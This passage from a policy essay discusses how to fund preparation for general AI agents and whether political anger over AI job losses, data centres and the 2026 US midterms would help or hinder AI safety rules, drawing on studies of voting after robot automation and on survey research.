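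Oil money usually goes straight to the state, whereas AI profits go to private companies, often in another country. A democracy with leading AI companies and a capable tax authority starts out more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea. A country that loses income tax to automation and buys its AI from abroad might have neither wages nor AI profits to tax, which could be worse than the resource curse.

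Drago and Laine propose three kinds of remedy. The first is to avert catastrophes with defensive technology, partly because a disaster could lead governments to concentrate control of AI. The second is to spread AI widely by building tools that make people more productive and, later, agents loyal to individual users, who would receive the agents' income and pay tax on it. The third is to make institutions more democratic, so that voters could still direct the wealth after their labour had lost its value. To keep people in charge, they would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

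The tools are the remedy most directly suited to a preparation period, but events have weakened the case for them the most. In April 2025, Drago and Laine pointed out that the fastest-growing AI startup sold a coding tool that kept a person firmly in control, but coding agents have spread widely since then. Tools could still keep people productive for longer in some fields, but companies will often choose an agent if it is cheaper.

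### Sharing and earmarking the gains

Public ownership of AI companies would let people benefit from AI whether or not they have jobs. Korinek and Lockwood describe a public wealth fund with shares in these companies as a kind of insurance, because it pays most if AI transforms the economy and shifts most income away from workers. Suppose AI companies were worth $5 trillion and the US government bought 10 percent of them. If the fund paid out 3 percent of its value a year, each of 340 million Americans would get about $44. If the companies became 20 times as valuable, each person would get about $880 a year, which wouldn't replace a salary.

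A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. Signing one early, when such profits are unlikely, costs almost nothing, but a company can abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its nonprofit. It dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring, which gave the nonprofit a stake in the company. A contract that outsiders could enforce would be safer.

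McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, wants taxes that capture part of AI's gains to pay for income support and help with changing jobs. These are good uses of the money, but they would compete with safety research. Earmarking, or reserving tax revenue for a particular purpose, could protect a share for that research. One percent of the chatbot tax in the earlier example would be $48 million a year, more than three times the American testing center's budget. Legislators could undo the benefit by cutting the center's ordinary funding by the same amount, so the law would also need to set a minimum for that funding.

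Existing laws do a little of this, mostly without AI in mind:

| Measure | What it does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| American investment accounts for children | The government puts in $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028 | Even tenfold growth would give each child only $10,000 |
| British and French digital services taxes | Large online platforms pay 2 or 3 percent of certain revenues | They were designed for businesses such as search engines and online marketplaces |
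| Global minimum tax on large companies | Participating countries tax profits at 15 percent or more | A 2026 agreement exempted American companies from much of it |

None of these measures reserves money for AI safety, and the larger investment deductions in the 2025 American law reduce what the government collects from companies during the boom. Legislators could pass a tax now that takes effect only if labour's share of national income falls below a set level. That would address the loss of wages without waiting for a new political agreement. The experts, stockpiles and safety research cost far less and are needed sooner, so governments would do better to pay for them from existing budgets.

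## Whether political disruption would help or hinder

A government can have enough money to prepare for general agents but lack the political will to spend it. Job losses and other upheaval from AI might create that will. Angry voters could make AI a leading issue, and unions, parents and safety campaigners could form a coalition that has more influence than the industry's lobbyists. A newly elected government could then treat its victory as a mandate for strict rules. President Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal of the 1930s under similar pressure from strikers and from rivals who wanted something more radical.

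The same anger could also get in the way. Politicians might concentrate on jobs and forget about general agents. Voters might blame immigrants or foreign factories for what AI had done. If one party made AI regulation its cause, the other might oppose it. A frightened legislature might also pass a bad law because no better one was ready.

### Why jobs could crowd out safety

In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, written soon after OpenAI released its first agents in early 2025, Anton Leicht expects jobs to dominate the debate about AI. He argues that people notice when they or their friends lose work, and that job security strongly affects how they vote. Parties also have long practice at promising to protect jobs, so they can apply old plans to the new technology. Causes without an obvious connection to jobs, including safety, would then get fewer headlines and less of legislators' time.

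Leicht is probably right that safety's share of the attention would fall, but total attention to AI might rise. Suppose Congress holds ten hearings on AI a year, and five are about safety. If job losses raise the total to 60 and safety's share drops to 10 percent, six hearings are still about safety. Crowding out does harm only if the share falls faster than the total grows, or if lawmakers think they have dealt with AI once they have passed a jobs bill.

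Safety advocates would also have to choose their allies. They could join the workers whose jobs AI threatens, since both groups might welcome slower development, but pro-technology officials would trust them less. They could side with those officials, and risk losing influence along with them if voters turned against AI. Or they could stay neutral and offer technical proposals to everyone. Leicht doubts that neutrality could win anything as politically difficult as a slowdown, because no politician would have a strong reason to fight for it. Even a few organizations choosing a side would also make the rest look partisan.

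Disruption could also weaken the supporters of rapid AI development. President Trump's coalition includes technology executives who want to move as fast as possible and voters to whom he promised jobs. Leicht compares the likely conflict between these groups to their December 2024 dispute over visas for skilled foreign workers, which the executives mostly won. The executives might not win again if the voters were losing their own jobs.

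### When a backlash would begin

Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in May 2026 that the real backlash against AI had not started. In Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, he distinguishes anxiety about AI from a backlash, in which people demand specific, punitive policies. He predicts a backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points (about 3.4 million people in the United States) and the public clearly blames AI.

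Hall calls the threshold speculative. He chose it because recent estimates suggest that each extra percentage point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point, and a two-point drop would have been enough for Trump to lose the 2024 election. But those estimates come mostly from downturns. AI might put people out of work while output grows quickly, and nobody knows how voters would react to that.

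The reaction could spread well beyond people who lose their jobs. Hall cites research showing voters judge the economy partly by how people like them are doing, so a nurse whose job is safe might still vote differently after her son fails to find office work. He expects voters to demand much more than the shorter working weeks and public wealth funds that AI companies have suggested. They might want bans on AI in whole industries, a right for workers to refuse automation, or the break-up of the largest AI companies.

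Hall wants economists to draft and test better rules in advance, to avoid bad ones written in a hurry. He also proposes measures that take effect automatically, such as profit-sharing that begins once job losses pass a set level. Governments would need a reliable way to tell which losses AI had caused, and they don't have one. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies to state whether automation contributed to a mass layoff, but a company that expects bad publicity has a reason to give another explanation.

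A bigger problem for anyone hoping a backlash will help with preparation is that mass unemployment could arrive after the most important decisions have been made. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected unemployment of only about 6 percent in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly, roughly one percentage point above their ordinary forecast. If they are right, unemployment might not reach Hall's threshold this decade. The AI Futures Project, however, expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027.

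### What voters did when factories automated

The best evidence on how automation affects voting comes from studies of industrial robots. In *We Were the Robots*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) studied 83 elections in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. They estimated each region's exposure to robots from the industries it had before robots became common and the number of robots those industries later bought. For example, a region that had many car factories in 1990 would count as highly exposed.

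Companies buy more robots when business is good, and good times also affect votes, so simply comparing robot purchases with votes could mislead. The economists therefore predicted each country's robot purchases from purchases by the same industries in other countries, which local politics could hardly have influenced. Radical-right parties won an extra 1.8 percentage points of the vote in regions one standard deviation more exposed to robots, almost a third of their 5.7 percent average.

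Survey data on about 100,000 voters showed the same pattern. People whose age, sex, education and region would once have led them into jobs that robots now do were less satisfied with their government and democracy, and felt less able to influence politics. Left-wing parties gained nothing overall, even though other research finds that workers at risk of automation want governments to do more about inequality. The later *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), by the same economists, found that the effect remained after accounting for hostility to immigrants and worries about social status.

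Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, looked for a similar effect in the 2016 American election. For 3,108 counties, they compared growth in local robot use with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote since 2012. Their preferred estimate implies that robots added about 1.1 percentage points to Trump's share in a county with average exposure. They calculate that Trump would have lost Michigan if exposure had grown 10 percent less. If it had hardly grown at all, they estimate that he would also have lost Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency.

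The study is decent evidence that robots helped Trump, but weak evidence that they won him the presidency. He won Michigan by fewer than 11,000 votes, so almost anything that helped him slightly could have decided the state. The calculation also assumes that everything else about the election would have stayed the same with fewer robots. In a check using European robot purchases, the estimate became too imprecise to be useful once all the study's controls were added.

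A review of this research by Gallego and Kurer (2022) finds that people who lose from automation do tend to turn against established parties. It also describes several results that complicate this picture:

- In Britain, workers in industries that invested heavily in computing got modest pay rises and became more likely to vote for the governing party.
- German regions that adopted more robots lost factory jobs but gained even more jobs in services. Workers in the growing occupations tend to hold progressive views, so the overall effect may have favoured newer left-wing parties.
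- Routine workers who feared for their jobs turned to right-wing populists, but those who actually became unemployed tended not to vote.

Compensation may not prevent the anger either. Gallego and Kurer found only one careful comparison of countries, and it suggests that generous early retirement and strong job protection didn't make workers at risk less likely to vote for populists. Colantone is more hopeful about the money, and told Bocconi University that firms that adopt robots succeed and so create wealth that governments could redistribute. Both may be right, since a payment can replace lost wages without restoring trust in the government.

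Robots changed elections without leading to many rules about robots, and this is the most important point for the preparation period. Gallego and Kurer suggest that workers partly blamed trade and immigration for harm that technology had caused. It is easier to be angry at foreigners than at machines, and politicians can offer tariffs and border controls as remedies. Parties rarely discussed automation in their programmes, and most of those that did wanted more of it. If AI follows this pattern, governments could fall because of its effects without anyone receiving a mandate to control it.

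### How far office automation may differ

Office workers may be harder to distract than factory workers were. Hall cites Anthropic figures in which the most exposed occupations include programmers, customer service representatives and data-entry clerks. Five states account for about half of Claude's use in the United States but only 38 percent of the country's working-age population. Many of the people affected would be educated city dwellers, who vote at high rates and often lean Democratic. They would probably also know which product had replaced them, because their employer would have asked them to use it first.

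The speed of automation could also matter. Gallego and Kurer think voters overlooked earlier automation partly because it was so gradual, and that sudden shocks are easier for politicians to exploit. In an ideal non-agentic period, a law firm might use AI tools to hire fewer new graduates each year. Nobody would be laid off, and the rejected applicants would never know why they were turned away. The cause would be much clearer if an agent took over a whole department's work in a month.

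But office workers might not be the main victims. Hall mentions an argument by the economists Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla that complicated jobs combine many tasks, some of which AI can't do, so simpler jobs might disappear first. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* reports that models of which occupations are vulnerable differ widely. Workers could still blame the wrong cause. Companies have been moving call centres abroad for decades, so someone who loses a customer service job to AI could easily believe that it went overseas. The car industry uses more than 70 percent of the robots counted in the robot studies, so those studies can't support a confident prediction about who will be angry this time.

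### What people say they would want

*Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, reports an experiment testing whether people in the United States and Canada react to AI as they do to offshoring, the movement of jobs abroad. In November 2023, 6,000 people read short descriptions of an economic change. Some read only about generative AI and the others only about offshoring. The researchers randomly varied the effects described. In one description, AI halved the price of smartphones, eliminated a quarter of factory jobs and increased data science jobs by 25 percent.

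People cared about prices at least as much as about jobs. People, especially Democrats, also preferred AI to offshoring with the same effects. AI that makes things cheaper might therefore meet less resistance than its effect on employment would suggest, at least among people who keep their jobs.

The researchers also asked about possible responses and summarized the answers in *The Coming AI Backlash* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), which shares its title with McGuire's essay. Retraining was the most popular, averaging 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, followed by regulation and then social spending. Limits on immigration averaged 3.4 and limits on trade 3.2. The article claims that supporters of every party preferred retraining, but in its own figures Republicans most favoured restricting immigration, at 4.0.

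Restricting immigration would do nothing about general agents and might speed up automation by making workers scarcer and more expensive. *Misattributed blame* (Wu, 2021) found that people tend to blame immigrants and workers abroad more than technology. According to the *Foreign Affairs* article, Wu found that when people hear that robots threaten jobs, Republicans become more hostile to immigrants and Democrats turn against trade.

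*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, by Borwein and colleagues, reports a more promising result from a survey of 6,056 people in the same two countries. Those who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. A demand for delay could support capability restraint, although voters might be content to delay AI in offices while research on general agents continued. Beliefs about who wins and loses from AI already followed party lines in the survey, so a cross-party coalition may become harder to build.

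All of these answers are to hypothetical questions. The large experiment also took place before companies sold capable agents, and Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree* quotes Magistro saying that attitudes to AI are still very malleable.

### Polls and data centres in 2026

By 2026, more American voters viewed AI negatively than positively, but polls conflicted on how much the issue mattered to them. McGuire cites a poll in which 26 percent of voters felt positive about AI and 46 percent negative. According to Hall, no more than 1 percent of people can have named AI when Fox News asked in April for the most important issue facing the country. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that in an NBC exit poll in November, 56 percent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

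Opinion may have shifted in those seven months, but the questions also differed. People who have to name an issue themselves usually choose something like prices or health care. When a pollster names the issue, many agree that it is important, and they can say the same about several others. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike because of their effect on electricity bills and the landscape.

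Opposition to data centres has grown fast. About seven in ten Americans oppose having an AI data centre in their area, up more than 30 points in less than a year, according to City Journal. They would rather live near a nuclear plant. In the November elections, the industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, in ten states. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, promised in her campaign to raise taxes on data centres, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*.

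These votes are a problem for Hall's account, because people demanded specific, punitive policies without any jump in unemployment. Hall anticipated this objection and cited an argument that much of the opposition comes from people who don't want large buildings nearby, whatever their use. That is plausible, but the measures restrict AI companies either way.

Political disruption could also slow AI down a little. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. If a company with 100 units of computing power planned to add 100 more but lost 45 percent of the addition, it would have 155 units instead of 200. With algorithms improving about threefold a year, it would make up the difference in about three months. The delay would be longer if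 the shortage also slowed research on algorithms, and shorter if the company built abroad.

### What the campaign money bought

AI companies, their investors and their critics spent heavily on the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single federal law that would override state AI laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

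| Groups | Spent by late June | Spent by November 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring light regulation | $22 million | $27.9 million |
| Favouring stronger regulation | Almost $28 million | $44.4 million |

The June figures come from Fortune (2026) and the November figures from Gage, and both rely on a tracker run by the news site Transformer. The figures cover spending reported to the federal election regulator, so they leave out state races. Leading the Future had far more money available than the table shows. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) described it in August as a $140 million network.

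Neither side can easily show that its spending worked. Fortune found in June that AI companies had gained very little from spending on 35 elections. Gage reports that two groups of AI populists, who want to curb the industry's power, together opposed 11 candidates, all of whom lost. That record is weaker evidence of influence in a year of so many upsets, because a group can choose to oppose candidates who are already in trouble.

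The campaigns also did little to inform voters about AI. By August, researchers had catalogued more than 175 advertisements from AI groups, most of which didn't discuss AI. A candidate who wins after an AI company pays for advertisements about grocery prices has no mandate on AI. The spending may also have helped the industry's critics, since Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that it made AI more visible to voters.

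### Whether AI decided the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, counted at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts that changed from Republican to Democratic.

Analysts disagree about how much AI contributed to the Democrats' midterm victory. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victory at least partly to Democrats' success in using voters' anxiety about technology. Hendrix (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy*, thinks the campaign proved that technology is no longer a side issue. The exit poll supports both views. But Hashim argues that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

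Hashim has the better case. Democrats gained almost everywhere, and even won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932. A national swing of that size seems to reflect voters' views of the president and the cost of living more than their views of AI. Showing that AI was decisive would require evidence that Democrats who campaigned on it did better than similar Democrats who didn't, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison yet. The ballot measures are much stronger evidence, because people voting on them were deciding only about data centres.

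The election result could still matter a lot for AI policy, whatever caused it. From January 2027, Democrats will be able to investigate AI companies, hold up nominations and bargain over spending. Hashim thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely. The day after the election, he estimated that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a Trump veto.

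### Whether anger over jobs has made general agents safer

So far, anger over jobs has produced few rules, and hardly any that would reduce the danger from general agents. Hall collected the AI bills that state legislators proposed or passed over three years. Most of the bills about work limit how employers use AI to monitor staff or to decide whom to hire and fire. Democrats tended to propose such limits, while Republicans preferred to collect data and plan training. None of the bills prepared for job losses on the scale that AI companies predict.

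California has come closest to combining the causes of AI safety and worker protection. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, the safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He later signed its milder successor, SB 53, at a time without mass unemployment. Two weeks after that, he vetoed SB 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, a union-backed bill that would have required a person to review an AI system's decision to fire someone.

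New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also mainly address catastrophic risks. Trump's executive order in June followed alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, not over jobs. Fear of dangerous AI has therefore done more to bring about safety rules than anger over jobs has.

That could change if unemployment rises, but much would depend on which demands politicians took up.

| Demand | Possible effect on general agents | Main weakness |
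|---|---|---|
| Human review of hiring and firing | Keeps people in charge of some decisions | Doesn't cover agents doing research inside AI companies |
| A ban on AI in certain occupations | Reduces the income that pays for new models | Companies can sell to other industries and countries |
| A moratorium on data centres | Slows the growth of computing power | Better algorithms make up for some of the loss |
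| Limits on immigration | None | May encourage companies to automate |

A national moratorium on data centre construction would be the most ambitious of these. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want one to last until strong regulations are in place. McGuire considers a draconian pause politically unsustainable, but also warns that the longer Congress does nothing, the more likely it is to react to a crisis with rules that protect nobody and damage American competitiveness. A construction ban without safety rules could have that effect, because companies could keep developing agents in their existing data centres.

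Two bills by Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, are the best evidence for the hopeful view. With the Democrat Mark Warner, he proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. With another Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, he proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require federal testing of the most advanced systems. The dangers it lists include loss of control and serious damage to labour markets. Hawley shows that a politician who worries about jobs can also take the risks of general agents seriously. A law that combined layoff reports with compulsory testing might attract enough Republicans to pass the Senate, and would give testers the legal access to models that they now lack.
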